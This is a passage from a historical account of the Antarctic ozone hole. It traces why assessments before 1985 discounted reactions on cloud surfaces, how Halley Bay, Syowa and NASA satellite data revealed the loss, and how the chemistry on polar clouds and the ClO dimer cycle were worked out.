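
### Where the argument failed

The 1977 comparisons hold only in sunlight. Sunlight splits chlorine nitrate in a few hours and produces the OH that frees chlorine from HCl. A surface reaction that takes a week can hardly compete with either process in the daytime at middle latitudes. In the polar night, neither process operates, and the surface reaction can proceed for months.

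The panel's assumption was natural for a forecast based on globally averaged models. The known ozone-destroying cycles also needed daylight, so reactions in the dark seemed unlikely to matter. But those reactions can change which compounds hold the chlorine when sunlight returns. The panel set HOCl aside as a poor reservoir because sunlight splits it so quickly, but the splitting releases a chlorine atom. If particles turn chlorine nitrate into HOCl during the winter, the first sunlight will free that chlorine almost at once.

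The panel's choice to consider only the ordinary haze was also defensible in 1977. Explorers had described clouds in the polar stratosphere, but satellites had not yet observed them systematically. But even the haze was more reactive than the panel thought. Solomon reports that some of the same chlorine chemistry takes place on particles at middle latitudes, especially after volcanic eruptions.

The treatment of HCl was weaker. The vapour-pressure argument was reasonable for warm droplets of strong acid but not for ice, because HCl dissolves readily in ice, as Molina, Tso and colleagues (1987) found in *Antarctic stratospheric chemistry of chlorine nitrate, hydrogen chloride, and ice*. The evidence from aerosol samples also had a flaw that the panel could have noticed at the time. Low chloride in the droplets shows that they store little chlorine, but a lot could still pass through them,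 because a fast surface reaction would use up HCl as it arrived and return the chlorine to the air as another gas. Hudson's panel noted that even a very small chloride content could mean large losses if droplets fell out of the stratosphere quickly, but it did not apply the same reasoning to chemical reactions.

The panel's list also omitted the reaction of HCl with chlorine nitrate. Each of its chlorine examples involved a single chlorine compound that either changed form on a surface or reacted with water. Chemists had some reason to overlook reactions between reservoirs. As Cox and colleagues explain, reservoir molecules have no unpaired electrons and generally react with each other much less readily than radicals do. Chlorine nitrate had also been added to the models only recently, in 1976. But reservoirs can outnumber active molecules by several orders of magnitude, so even a slow reaction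 between two reservoirs can matter if it releases active chlorine.

### Clouds and missing nitrogen dioxide

The case for ignoring polar clouds weakened soon after 1977. In 1982, as Solomon recounts, McCormick and colleagues published the first satellite observations of these clouds and named them "polar stratospheric clouds". They reported Antarctic clouds from June to late September, at heights of about 12 to 25 kilometres and temperatures below about 200 K, and found them more frequent than in the corresponding Arctic season. Anyone who suspected that surface reactions mattered could have used these observations to decide where and when to look for them.

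In 1978 John Noxon reported that the amount of NO₂ overhead fell abruptly towards the winter pole. Gas-phase chemistry could not explain this drop, which became known as the Noxon cliff. It mattered for ozone because NO₂ turns ClO back into chlorine nitrate, so chlorine would stay active longer in air that had lost its NO₂. In 1975 and 1982, other researchers reported unusually large amounts of nitric acid in polar air. Reactions on particles could explain both observations by converting nitrogen oxides into nitric acid.

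Solomon writes that scientists might arguably have predicted the hole before anyone observed it if they had understood the cliff better in the early 1980s. The WMO's 1985 assessment listed the cliff among the unsolved problems of stratospheric chemistry. The models' known errors in polar nitrogen were a good reason to distrust their polar chlorine as well, but those errors alone were not enough to identify the missing reactions.

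### Reactions on laboratory walls

Chemists had meanwhile seen the key reactions in their own apparatus. Cox and colleagues note that chemists had known for some time that HCl reacts quickly with chlorine nitrate in laboratory vessels. It was difficult to determine whether the molecules reacted in the gas or on the vessel walls.

Chemists measuring a gas reaction, as Howard and Evenson did, treat reactions on the vessel walls as a source of error to rule out. In studies of HCl and chlorine nitrate, the same care led chemists to subtract the surface reaction, which was the process that mattered. By 1985 most of them attributed the products to the walls, and Cox and colleagues concluded that any effect on the stratosphere would have to come from reactions on surfaces.

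A reaction can be fast in a flask but too slow to matter in the stratosphere. A round one-litre flask has about half a square centimetre of wall for each cubic centimetre of gas, some 40 million times more surface than the haze provides in the same volume. If chlorine nitrate in the flask lasts a minute on average before reacting on the wall, the formula above gives a reaction probability of only about 5 × 10⁻⁶. At that probability, the same reaction on the haze would take about a century. A chemist who saw the gas disappear within minutes could therefore still reasonably believe that the reaction was irrelevant 20 kilometres up. Chemists needed to know γ for ice at −80 °C, and measurements on glass at room temperature were a poor substitute.

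Rowland's group at the University of California, Irvine, pursued the question further than most. In 1976 it had published work on how sunlight splits chlorine nitrate, and the 1977 panel used its rate. In 1986 it reported that chlorine nitrate hydrolyzed more than 50 times faster on supposedly inert surfaces than in the gas. According to Rowland's review, model calculations in 1984 had already included this hydrolysis and the reaction of chlorine nitrate with HCl. They indicated that future ozone loss could be very much larger than in the standard forecasts. This was the clearest quantitative warning before 1985, but it depended on rates that nobody had measured on stratospheric particles. It also concerned future losses in general and did not single out Antarctica.

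### The 1985 assessment

DeMore, who had led the working group on laboratory data in 1977, was also a member of the 1985 chemistry panel. Cox and colleagues repeated the screening argument with a collision frequency of 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ per second, a range that covers the recalculated value. They again found that surfaces could not compete for fast-reacting radicals such as chlorine atoms and OH. This time, however, they gave much more attention to the reservoirs and calculated how large γ would have to be for each reaction to affect ozone chemistry:

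| Surface reaction | Smallest γ with a significant effect |
|---|---|
| N₂O₅ + H₂O | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| HCl + ClONO₂ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| ClONO₂ + H₂O | 5 × 10⁻³ |

These thresholds assume that a molecule collides with a droplet once every 10,000 seconds. At a γ of 5 × 10⁻⁴, a molecule would take almost eight months on average to react on a droplet, which would still have been fast enough to matter. If total chlorine exceeded 15 parts per billion, the thresholds for the two chlorine reactions might be ten times lower.

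Cox and colleagues wrote that the available experiments could not show which of these reactions were important, and that little was known about γ for the reservoir molecules. Measured values for other substances normally lay between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵, a range that includes the threshold for HCl and chlorine nitrate. They also mentioned polar clouds as a place where surface effects might occur, but concluded that the effects of aerosols on ozone chemistry "are minor". Their figures supported only a narrower conclusion, that surfaces had little effect on radicals and an unknown effect on reservoir molecules.

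Measurements on reactor walls did not settle the matter even after the ozone hole was known. In *A kinetics study of the homogeneous and heterogeneous components of the HCl + ClONO₂ reaction*, Friedl and colleagues (1986) used infrared light to follow the reaction in a flow reactor at 298 K. They found that the gas-phase reaction could be no faster than 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ cubic centimetres per molecule per second, a tenth of the level at which the 1985 panel thought it would matter. They then used the rate on the wall to estimate the rate on stratospheric aerosol. Because both molecules have to be on the surface together, they judged that the reaction would be negligible under most stratospheric conditions. This did not rule out a role for polar clouds, but a room-temperature experiment could not show how much HCl would collect on ice.

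### Could the omission have been avoided?

The argument that the error was avoidable rests on how much had already been published. By 1982, journals had reported the clouds, the missing NO₂ and the excess nitric acid, and the 1977 panel had asked for the relevant type of measurement. O'Reilly, Brysse and colleagues (2011), in *Characterizing uncertainty in expert assessments*, compare ozone assessments with assessments of the West Antarctic ice sheet. They find that the assessors described uncertainty about parameters fairly well but had much more trouble with uncertainty about a model's structure, which they sometimes avoided entirely. The 1985 treatment of surface reactions partly fits that description. The assessors discussed the missing reactions openly, but the discussion never changed the forecast or its stated range.

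Experimental difficulty and competing priorities explain much of the delay. Hudson blamed the shortage of surface data largely on the difficulty of the experiments. The panel also used its sensitivity study to decide which hydrogen-radical reactions laboratories should measure first. This was a sensible way to improve a model, but it favoured reactions already in the model, because no sensitivity could be calculated for a reaction without a rate there. The request to study chlorine nitrate on surfaces therefore had to compete without an estimate of how much ozone was at stake.

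The experiments were difficult but feasible. Within about two years of the report of the hole, Molina's team and Tolbert, Rossi and colleagues (1987), in *Reaction of Chlorine Nitrate with Hydrogen Chloride and Water at Antarctic Stratospheric Temperatures*, had both studied these reactions on ice. That speed suggests that researchers in the early 1980s mainly lacked a strong reason to do the work.

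Scientific caution may have contributed too. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2012) argue that scientists tend to "err on the side of least drama", because norms such as restraint and scepticism make them wary of alarming predictions. Their ozone example concerns later forecasts of Arctic losses, so it is only indirect evidence about the years before 1985. Their argument fits the limited influence of the 1984 calculations, but the National Research Council published a forecast of 16.5% ozone loss in 1979, when measured gas reaction rates implied a loss of that size. A reluctance to rely on unmeasured rates explains both cases better than a reluctance to forecast large losses.

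There is also a good argument that nobody could have forecast the hole itself. Even with the right surface rates, a modeller in 1984 would have needed to represent the polar vortex and the cycle that starts with two ClO molecules. According to Solomon, that cycle causes about three quarters of the ozone removal in the hole, and it went unrecognised until 1987.

This argument excuses the failure to predict a severe loss over Antarctica in spring, but not the confidence that surfaces hardly mattered. Leaving out surface reactions was a reasonable working choice in 1977, given what the panel knew and that it had asked for measurements. By 1985 chemists had identified the reaction, calculated the reaction probability at which it would become important and located clouds on which it might occur, but they still had no measurement showing that the true probability was below that level. The assessment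 could have reported the standard forecast together with the much larger losses calculated in 1984, and stated that the choice between them depended on an experiment nobody had done.

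## Checking the forecast against measurements over Antarctica

Ozone measurements could have revealed the gap in the models before anyone studied reactions on ice. But scientists used the same models to decide where to look for ozone loss, and the models predicted it in the upper stratosphere.

### Where scientists expected the loss

*The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) reports that before 1985 the consensus was that the effect of CFCs would appear first near 40 kilometres, where ozone varies relatively little from natural causes. Scientists expected column ozone to fall by a global average of only about 1% per decade, a trend that natural variation and small calibration errors would hide for a decade or longer.

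NASA's satellite instruments were not stable enough to detect ozone changes as small as the models predicted. Nimbus 7, launched in October 1978, carried two instruments that measured ozone from the ultraviolet sunlight that the atmosphere scatters back to space. The Total Ozone Mapping Spectrometer (TOMS) mapped column ozone over the globe, and SBUV also measured how ozone varied with altitude. Contaminants settled on the optical surfaces of both within a year, and an international panel judged them unsuitable for monitoring such small changes.

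NASA found a way to improve the column measurements in about 1983. Even so, Hartmann, Watson and colleagues report in *Observations and Theories Related to Antarctic Ozone Changes* that the TOMS satellite instrument drifted by about 0.4% a year relative to the Dobson instruments on the ground, four times the trend it was supposed to detect.

The Antarctic loss was far above this threshold. In late winter and early spring, ozone south of 70°S was 100 to 150 DU lower in 1987 than in 1979, a much larger difference than the 10 to 15 DU that Hartmann and colleagues allowed for the drift.

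Few people were measuring ozone over Antarctica. Most ground stations were in the Northern Hemisphere, and Rowland notes that nobody had measured ozone in the south polar region before preparations began for the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide research programme. The Dobson instruments in Antarctica measured the total ozone in the column of air above them, so they were poorly suited to detecting a loss at 40 kilometres but well suited to detecting a large loss lower down.

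### The Halley Bay record

The British Antarctic Survey's *Metadata about the BAS ozone data* lists the first Dobson instrument at Halley Bay, at 76°S, from September 1956. The Sun stays below the horizon there in midwinter, and regular measurements start again only in September, just as the ozone hole develops. At noon on 1 October the Sun is still so low that its light passes through about three times as much ozone as it would from directly overhead.

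To calculate column ozone, observers also need to know what the instrument would read above the atmosphere. They have to infer this value, called the extraterrestrial constant, and an error in it distorts all the results. Joseph Farman, who ran the survey's ozone work, found that the constants for its various instruments were inconsistent. In *Ozone measurements at British Antarctic Survey stations* (1977), he corrected them and recalculated the data for Halley Bay and a second station, Argentine Islands. This gave the survey a consistent baseline before the steep decline began.

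Jonathan Shanklin joined the survey in 1977 and took on a backlog of readings written on paper. UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* describes how he prepared a display for an open day, when the public was worried about spray cans and the supersonic airliner Concorde. He compared that year's ozone values with those of a decade earlier, expecting them to match, but they did not. The rest of the backlog showed that spring ozone had been falling since the late 1970s.

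By 1984 the ozone layer over Halley Bay was about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades. According to RealClimate, a blog run by climate scientists, October ozone there first fell below 200 DU in 1983. Together, these figures imply an earlier level of about 300 DU.

Several checks made an instrument fault unlikely. The survey replaced the Dobson instrument at Halley Bay during the decline, and the old and new instruments were both at the station for a month around the start of 1982. Ozone fell both before and after the replacement. A Dobson instrument at Argentine Islands, at 65°S, also showed a decline, though a smaller one. This fits the station's position, which Shanklin describes as at the margin of the polar vortex.

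Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin published the results in May 1985 in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*. They criticised the practice of treating one-dimensional models for 30°N as global estimates. They cited, among other work, the 1983 model of Cicerone and colleagues, which had neither a polar night nor a vortex.

Satellite data later confirmed the decline but raised a question about when it started. Hartmann and colleagues give these October values for the belt between 70°S and 80°S, which includes Halley Bay:

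| Year | Average ozone (DU) | Lowest value (DU) |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 306 | 240 |
| 1971 | 334 | 249 |
| 1972 | 337 | 237 |
| 1979 | 333 | 235 |
| 1980 | 270 | 212 |
| 1981 | 266 | 206 |
| 1982 | 283 | 186 |
| 1983 | 245 | 166 |
| 1984 | 240 | 162 |

Average ozone fell by 28% between 1979 and 1984, close to the loss at Halley Bay. The satellite data show no decline between the early 1970s and 1979, but the ground data suggest that ozone was already somewhat lower during the 1970s. Antarctic ozone varies so much from year to year that Hartmann and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about that decade.

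### Chubachi's measurements at Syowa

Shigeru Chubachi had already reported low ozone at Syowa, a Japanese station at 69°S. *Preliminary result of ozone observations at Syowa Station* (Chubachi, 1984) describes measurements made from February 1982 to January 1983, using moonlight during the winter darkness. Chubachi's team also made 49 soundings with balloon-borne ozone sensors. Bhartia and McPeters write that the balloon data showed unusually low ozone in the lower stratosphere, but that Chubachi's conference report attracted little attention.

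Chubachi's own summary instead highlights a rapid rise in ozone. Column ozone over Syowa began to rise on 28 October 1982 and went from 240 to 380 DU within 34 hours, as the stratosphere suddenly warmed. If weather could change ozone that much in a day and a half, one year of observations could not show that a low spring was part of a lasting decline.

Syowa had older data, which Chubachi and Kondoh analyzed in *On the Relationship Between the Monthly Mean of Total Ozone Amounts* (1986). The measurements went back to 1961, with gaps from 1962 to 1965, when the station was closed, and in 1973, when the instrument was overhauled. Adding data from 1977 to 1983 lowered the October and November averages, which they took as a sign of declining ozone. They also found a correlation of 0.92 between October ozone and the temperature of the lower stratosphere, so a scientist could easily have blamed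 a low reading on a cold spring. The Halley Bay paper had come out a year earlier.

The groups working in Antarctica also knew little of each other's data. *A Special Ozone Observation at Syowa Station, Antarctica* (Chubachi, 1985) states that only two ozone stations, Syowa and the South Pole, were operating on the continent. But Halley Bay had by then been measuring ozone for more than 25 years.

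### What happened to the satellite data

NASA's software flagged the low values but did not delete them, and NASA's scientists were investigating them almost a year before the British paper came out. In the popular but incorrect story, the software threw the values out as errors, and NASA found the hole only by going back to its data after the paper appeared. In the RealClimate article, the author admits to having told this story repeatedly before looking for a source.

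The software flagged data because of how it calculated ozone. Different vertical distributions of ozone can send similar amounts of ultraviolet light back to a satellite, so the calculation needs a realistic starting profile. NASA's software used 21 standard profiles, based largely on earlier measurements, with column ozone between 200 and 650 DU, and could not reliably process values far outside that range. According to RealClimate, it flagged values below 180 DU. The lowest October value in the table above first drops below that limit in 1983, which would explain why flagged data suddenly became common that year.

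Data processing was running about nine months late. Bhartia and McPeters say that the team at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center processed the October 1983 data in June 1984, while RealClimate puts the start in August. The team noticed the flagged values within hours, according to Bhartia and McPeters, and soon ruled out a fault in the satellite. It then looked for ground measurements to compare with the satellite data.

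The South Pole station had a trusted Dobson instrument and regularly sent its data to an international archive. For October 1983 it reported about 300 DU, a normal value and roughly twice what the satellite showed. These figures were wrong because the operators had read the wrong channels on the instrument, but the station's scientists did not retract them until 1986. The Halley Bay readings would have supported the satellite measurements, but the survey did not send them to the archive.

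New measurements from the South Pole in October 1984 agreed with the satellite. In December the Goddard team submitted an abstract for a conference in Prague. Bhartia and colleagues presented the first satellite map of the hole there in August 1985, showing ozone loss over an area the size of Antarctica. The paper's title referred to "anomalously small ozone densities" in October of 1983 and 1984.

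The two groups had also missed a chance to compare measurements. In October 1983 Shanklin wrote to NASA's Wallops Island centre, reporting values of around 200 DU and asking whether satellite data could confirm them. Wallops ran balloon studies and was not directly involved in the satellite work. Its staff passed the letter to a colleague, but there is no record that anyone contacted Goddard, which had not yet processed that season's data. In a comment on the RealClimate article, Shanklin recalls also asking a NASA group that handled satellite comparisons, and writes that "fortunately there was no reply."

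Farman was more critical of NASA in an oral-history interview quoted below the RealClimate article. He said that the software had flagged about 70% of one October's data and that nobody was looking. But he also thought that NASA knew about the low values by around January 1985, and conceded that "at least they didn't delete it". The December abstract, which is better evidence than either side's memory, shows that the Goddard team had recognised the anomaly before the British paper appeared.

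The popular story is partly true, because assumptions based on past ozone levels did hinder the team's work. It had to extend its standard profiles below 200 DU before it could map the hole. However, the incorrect readings from the South Pole delayed confirmation longer than the flag did.

### Farman's explanation

Farman and colleagues attributed the ozone loss to chlorine and plotted the fall in October ozone against the rise in CFCs. The two matched well, but this was weak evidence by itself, since many things change steadily over twenty years. They also reported that the circulation of the lower stratosphere had apparently not changed, which counted against the idea that winds were bringing in less ozone. Other scientists continued to propose explanations based on air movement or the solar cycle.

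Their proposed mechanism used only gas-phase reactions and centred on the ratio of nitrogen dioxide (NO₂) to nitric oxide (NO). Two reactions that turn NO into NO₂ are:

- NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂
- NO + ClO → NO₂ + Cl

Farman and colleagues argued that the Antarctic stratosphere was uniquely sensitive to chlorine because it stayed very cold until several weeks after the spring equinox. Nitric oxide (NO) turns into nitrogen dioxide (NO₂) when it reacts with ozone or with chlorine monoxide (ClO). The reaction with ozone slows sharply in the cold, while the reaction with ClO does not, so extra chlorine has an unusually strong effect on the ratio of NO₂ to NO in very cold air. More NO₂ can lead to more ozone loss through its reaction with oxygen atoms, and the ClO reaction also releases a chlorine atom, which can destroy ozone. Farman and colleagues thought that this effect, combined with how ultraviolet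 light is distributed with height over the pole, could account for the loss.

They were right about chlorine and about the cold, which turned out to matter mainly because it allows clouds to form. But their mechanism relied on oxygen atoms, which are too scarce in the lower stratosphere in spring, and on NO₂, which Noxon had already found to be scarce towards the winter pole. Gas-phase reactions also could not free enough chlorine from its reservoirs.

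The mistake did little harm, because the measurements did not depend on the explanation. Chemists could reject the proposed mechanism, but they still had to explain why a third of the ozone was missing.

### What the long record contributed

An earlier satellite, Nimbus 4, launched in 1970, had occasionally measured lower ozone over Antarctica than anywhere else in the world, but scientists could not tell whether these readings were real. Bhartia and McPeters write that readings of 200 DU would not have surprised NASA in 1983. The steady fall over many years was the surprise, and Halley Bay had a record long enough to show it.

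That record began before CFCs had added much chlorine to the stratosphere, so it showed what a normal Antarctic spring looked like. It also covered more than one 11-year solar cycle, which Shanklin considers enough to rule out the Sun as the cause. Nobody had set up the station to test the CFC forecasts, so the small loss expected at 40 kilometres did not affect where or when the observers measured.

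The measurements were of little use until someone plotted them. Detailed readings usually took more than a year to reach Cambridge by ship, and then joined a backlog. Shanklin recalls being the first to plot the spring minimum values over the whole period. The plot convinced Farman that the decline was real.

Sources disagree about how long the hole would have gone unnoticed without Halley Bay. A 2015 analysis by the consultancy Deloitte, cited by UKRI, estimated that the 1987 agreement to control CFCs would have come five to ten years later without the British discovery. RealClimate argues that NASA, the South Pole group or the Japanese would have reported the hole soon enough to have a similar effect on the negotiations. The Goddard abstract supports RealClimate's view that others would soon have reported the hole, since NASA presented its map only three months after the British paper.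 But without Halley Bay, the evidence for a long-term decline would have come from satellite data with a gap for most of the 1970s, the interrupted Syowa series and a South Pole record that had just been wrong by a factor of two.

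## Finding the missing reactions, 1986 to 1989

By 1986, satellite measurements and those from three ground stations both showed that ozone over Antarctica was falling steeply each spring, but scientists knew little else about the air where this happened. In *Polar Ozone*, a chapter of a 1989 international assessment, Grose, Jones and colleagues describe three very different theories that scientists developed while data were scarce.

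### Three rival explanations

Some meteorologists thought that air movements, rather than chemical reactions, had lowered the ozone. Tung and colleagues pointed out that by the end of winter the Antarctic stratosphere is so cold that it gives off hardly any more heat. Returning sunlight might then warm the air enough to make it rise, bringing ozone-poor air up from below. To explain why the ozone decline had begun only recently, the theory also required a long-term change in the circulation, perhaps caused by volcanic particles or changing sea temperatures.

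Callis and Natarajan attributed the hole to solar activity, which had peaked around 1980 and might have produced large amounts of nitrogen oxides high above the stratosphere. In the polar night, with no sunlight to break them up, these gases could sink into the ozone layer and destroy ozone when the Sun returned. If so, the hole was natural and would shrink as solar activity declined.

Several groups of chemists suspected chlorine, as Farman did. They proposed reactions on polar clouds to explain how it could be freed from its reservoir compounds.

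Each theory implied a different mixture of gases inside the vortex:

| | Rising air | Nitrogen oxides from solar activity | Chlorine freed on clouds | Measured, mostly in 1986 and 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of greatest loss | 10–20 km | Higher up | 10–20 km | 10–25 km |
| Nitrogen dioxide | No firm prediction | High | Low | Very low |
| Nitrous oxide | High | Low | No firm prediction | Low |
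| ClO | Normal or low | Normal or low | Very high | About 100 times normal |

The two chemical theories differed most clearly over nitrogen dioxide (NO₂). The solar theory required plenty of it to destroy ozone, while the chlorine theory required very little, because NO₂ turns ClO back into chlorine nitrate. Measurements at New Zealand's Scott Base had shown remarkably low NO₂ in the Antarctic spring before anyone announced the hole, so there was evidence against the solar theory from the start.

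Nitrous oxide was the best test of the rising-air theory. It comes from the ground and becomes scarcer with height, so rising air would have brought more of it into the ozone layer. Instruments on the 1987 flights measured unusually little, which meant the air in the vortex had sunk during the winter.

The timing of the loss was also evidence against rising air as the cause. Ozone warms the stratosphere, so a chemical loss should cool the air some weeks later, whereas rising air should cool it before or during the loss. Satellite data showed that ozone fell mainly in September, and Grose and colleagues conclude that this loss caused the cooling seen in October. The rapid September fall was new, since average ozone at Halley Bay had stayed between 282 and 306 DU throughout September between 1957 and 1973.

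The meteorologists were right that weather affects the hole. The spring of 1988 was warmer than the spring of 1987, and the lowest satellite readings of ozone above about 15 kilometres were 140–145 DU, compared with 101–109 DU the year before. But chlorine had not fallen between the two years, so one shallow hole was not evidence against the chlorine theory.

### The surface reaction proposed in 1986

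Susan Solomon, a chemist at the US government's Aeronomy Laboratory, set out the case for chlorine at a NASA workshop in March 1986. Her workshop paper, *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone* (Solomon, 1986), listed four conditions that any chemical explanation had to meet. The process had to be essentially confined to the Southern Hemisphere and depend strongly on latitude. It had to shorten the time needed to destroy ozone at 15 to 20 kilometres from years to a few months, and it had to have grown stronger over about twenty years.

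The last condition suggested chlorine, but in gas-phase models almost all of the chlorine was in the reservoirs, with HCl and chlorine nitrate each about 100 times as abundant as ClO near 20 kilometres. A chlorine explanation therefore needed a process that could reverse this ratio. Solomon took up Rowland's suggestion, made at a 1984 meeting, that the two reservoirs react rapidly with each other on surfaces. Antarctic clouds supplied the surfaces, and such clouds were far rarer in the warmer north.

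Solomon and Garcia wrote the journal article of the same title (1986) with Rowland and Donald Wuebbles of the Livermore laboratory. It used balloon data to show that most of the loss lay between about 10 and 20 kilometres. Known gas reactions could not explain the loss, but adding the surface reaction to a model produced ozone changes consistent with the observations. The model also gave roughly the right amounts of nitric acid and NO₂, which supported the theory more strongly than the ozone match did, because the theory had been devised to explain the ozone loss. However, the reaction of chlorine nitrate with water gave similar ozone changes, so the comparison could not show which surface reaction was responsible.

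Grose and colleagues credit McElroy and colleagues with proposing the same reaction between the reservoirs in 1986. McElroy's group also emphasised that bromine could help chlorine destroy ozone.

The 1986 proposals explained how clouds could free chlorine, but they lacked the main way in which that chlorine destroys ozone. Besides bromine, Solomon had suggested a cycle in which ClO reacts with the hydrogen radical HO₂ to form HOCl, which sunlight then splits. But an infrared measurement of HOCl over Antarctica in 1987 implied that this cycle removed only about 0.02% of column ozone a day, while the actual loss was 1–2% a day.

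### How the clouds prepare the air

The process begins in the polar night, when the vortex isolates the air over Antarctica. As this air cools, it sinks, carrying down chlorine that sunlight has released from CFCs higher up. By spring 1987, air at about 18 kilometres inside the vortex held more than 2.5 parts per billion of chlorine released from CFCs and similar source gases. Normally, nearly all of this chlorine would have been in the reservoirs.

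The cold then produces clouds, although the stratosphere is extremely dry. Hamill and Toon (1991), in *Polar Stratospheric Clouds and the Ozone Hole*, calculate that the stratosphere's 5 parts per million of water vapour can form ice only below about 188 K (−85 °C). Satellites had also detected clouds several degrees too warm to be ice. In 1986 Toon and colleagues, and separately Crutzen and Arnold, suggested that these clouds contained frozen nitric acid. The likely form was nitric acid trihydrate, a crystal with three water molecules for each molecule of acid, which forms between about 191 and 195 K. A flight on 17 August 1987 tested the idea. Instruments on the aircraft detected particles rich in nitrate in a cloud that was too warm for ice.

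HCl and chlorine nitrate react on the cloud particles to form molecular chlorine (Cl₂), which escapes into the air, and nitric acid (HNO₃), which stays in the particle. Chlorine nitrate can also react with the ice to form HOCl. Solomon's 1999 review lists a further surface reaction in which HOCl and HCl form Cl₂ and water, so HCl can react even where chlorine nitrate has already reacted with the ice.

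Freeing the chlorine would not be enough if NO₂ could quickly return it to chlorine nitrate. According to Hamill and Toon, modellers who added surface reactions but kept ordinary amounts of nitrogen oxides still could not reproduce the observed loss. The clouds remove this obstacle by taking up nitrogen. Dinitrogen pentoxide, which forms from NO₂ at night, reacts with water on the particles:

N₂O₅ + H₂O → 2HNO₃

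If the particles later evaporate, they return the nitric acid to the air, and sunlight can slowly turn it back into NO₂. But some particles grow large enough to fall out of the ozone layer and take the nitrogen with them, a process called denitrification. Particles a few micrometres across sink a few kilometres a week. In one calculation that Grose and colleagues present for Arctic conditions, severe denitrification doubled the amount of ClO left nine days after the air passed through a cloud.

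When the Sun returns, it splits Cl₂ and HOCl first because they absorb visible and near-ultraviolet light, which reaches the lower stratosphere even when the Sun is close to the horizon. Splitting nitric acid or making new ozone requires shorter wavelengths, which hardly get through until the Sun is higher. Chlorine therefore has several weeks to destroy ozone before NO₂ returns and starts to rebuild the reservoirs. The vortex breaks up later in spring and lets in ozone-rich air from lower latitudes.

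### Cycles that need no oxygen atoms

Even with all this chlorine active, the cycle of ClO with oxygen atoms is too slow at 18 kilometres to make the hole. Chemists had studied the reaction of ClO with itself since the 1950s, and some had suggested that two ClO molecules could join into a larger one, but nobody had linked it to ozone loss over Antarctica. In 1987 Molina and Molina proposed that this molecule, the ClO dimer (ClOOCl), was the missing link:

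1. ClO + ClO + M → ClOOCl + M
2. ClOOCl + light → Cl + ClOO
3. ClOO + M → Cl + O₂ + M
4. Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂ (this step happens twice, once for each chlorine atom)

Each round of the cycle turns two ozone molecules into three ordinary oxygen molecules and regenerates both ClO molecules. All four steps take place in the gas phase. The cycle needs sunlight but no free oxygen atoms, so it can run where the older cycle barely works.

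Cold air makes the cycle more efficient. The dimer forms just over twice as fast at 190 K as at 250 K, and in the cold it survives long enough for light to split it. Above about 210 K, it increasingly breaks back into two ClO molecules first, and that path destroys no ozone.

A short calculation shows how much ozone the dimer cycle can remove. Air at 18 kilometres in the Antarctic spring contains about 2 × 10¹⁸ molecules per cubic centimetre, so 1 part per billion of ClO is 2 × 10⁹ molecules. A suitable rate constant for step 1 is 1.5 × 10⁻¹³, close to the lower values that laboratories obtained in 1989. If sunlight splits every dimer, then

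ozone loss = 2k[ClO]² = 2 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹³) × (2 × 10⁹)² = 1.2 × 10⁶ molecules per cubic centimetre per second

Ten hours of sunlight would remove about 4.3 × 10¹⁰ ozone molecules, or 1.1% of the 4 × 10¹² assumed earlier for this height. A daily loss of that size would make a large hole within a season.

The models needed both the surface reactions and the dimer cycle. The table shows how long each gas cycle would take, in continuous sunlight, to remove as much ozone as there is at 18 kilometres. The lower ClO concentration was used earlier for this height, and the higher one is possible only after surface reactions have freed the chlorine.

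| ClO at 18 km | Through ClO + O | Through the dimer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 parts per trillion | 40 years | 260 years |
| 1 part per billion | 290 days | 39 days |

Adding only the dimer cycle to the old models would have made almost no difference, so a modeller who tried it could reasonably have removed it. The surface reactions alone would have raised ClO fiftyfold, but ozone loss would still have been too slow to form the hole in a single spring. A modeller who tested either addition alone would therefore have underestimated its importance.

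The dimer cycle also makes ozone loss rise faster than chlorine does. Doubling ClO doubles the loss from the cycle involving oxygen atoms but quadruples the loss from the dimer cycle.

Bromine provides a second route without oxygen atoms. It comes partly from halons, which are bromine-containing gases used in fire extinguishers, and partly from natural sources:

- Br + O₃ → BrO + O₂
- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
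- BrO + ClO → Br + Cl + O₂

Bromine is effective at only a few parts per trillion because it stays in active form more of the time than chlorine does. Sunlight splits bromine nitrate much faster than chlorine nitrate, so NO₂ cannot keep bromine inactive for long. But the cycle also needs ClO, so bromine too destroys more ozone once the clouds have freed the chlorine.

About half the time, the reaction of BrO with ClO produces chlorine dioxide (OClO). This usually causes no net ozone loss, because sunlight splits OClO into ClO and an oxygen atom that can make ozone again. OClO was still useful to the expeditions because a lot of it meant the air held a lot of active chlorine.

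### Measuring the reactions on ice

In 1987 Molina and colleagues passed chlorine nitrate over ice near 200 K and measured the gases by infrared spectroscopy and gas chromatography. On ice containing 0.3–1% HCl, the reaction probability γ was about 0.05 to 0.1. Cl₂ appeared within a few milliseconds at most, and the nitric acid stayed in the ice. Without HCl, chlorine nitrate reacted with the ice with a γ of about 0.02.

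Tolbert and colleagues worked at 185 K with a different apparatus, a small reaction chamber attached to a mass spectrometer. They measured 0.009 ± 0.002 for chlorine nitrate on pure ice. They also found that essentially all the HCl in the ice could react, including HCl below the surface. In 1988, a third experimenter, Leu, reported 0.06 for pure ice and 0.11–0.27 for ice with HCl.

The results differed by a factor of several, but even the lower ones were high enough to make the reaction between the reservoirs significant. The 1985 assessment had calculated that a γ of 5 × 10⁻⁴ would be enough, and Molina's values were 100 to 200 times higher. In the cloud described earlier, a γ of 0.05 gives an average reaction time of about a day and a half, and even Tolbert's lower value gives only about eight days.

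The amount of HCl on the ice was harder to determine. Molina's team first thought that HCl dissolved throughout the crystal, while Wolff and colleagues argued that it hardly dissolved at all and that surface melting had misled the experimenters. Further experiments showed that ice took up HCl readily below 180 K, where no liquid was present, but only in a layer a few hundred ångströms deep (a few hundred-thousandths of a millimetre). That layer held enough HCl for the reaction. A larger gap in 1989 was that chemists had not yet confirmed that these reactions were equally fast on nitric acid trihydrate, which made up the more common clouds.

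Grose and colleagues remark that chemists had published essentially nothing on reactions induced by ice before the hole made the subject important.

### The expeditions of 1986 and 1987

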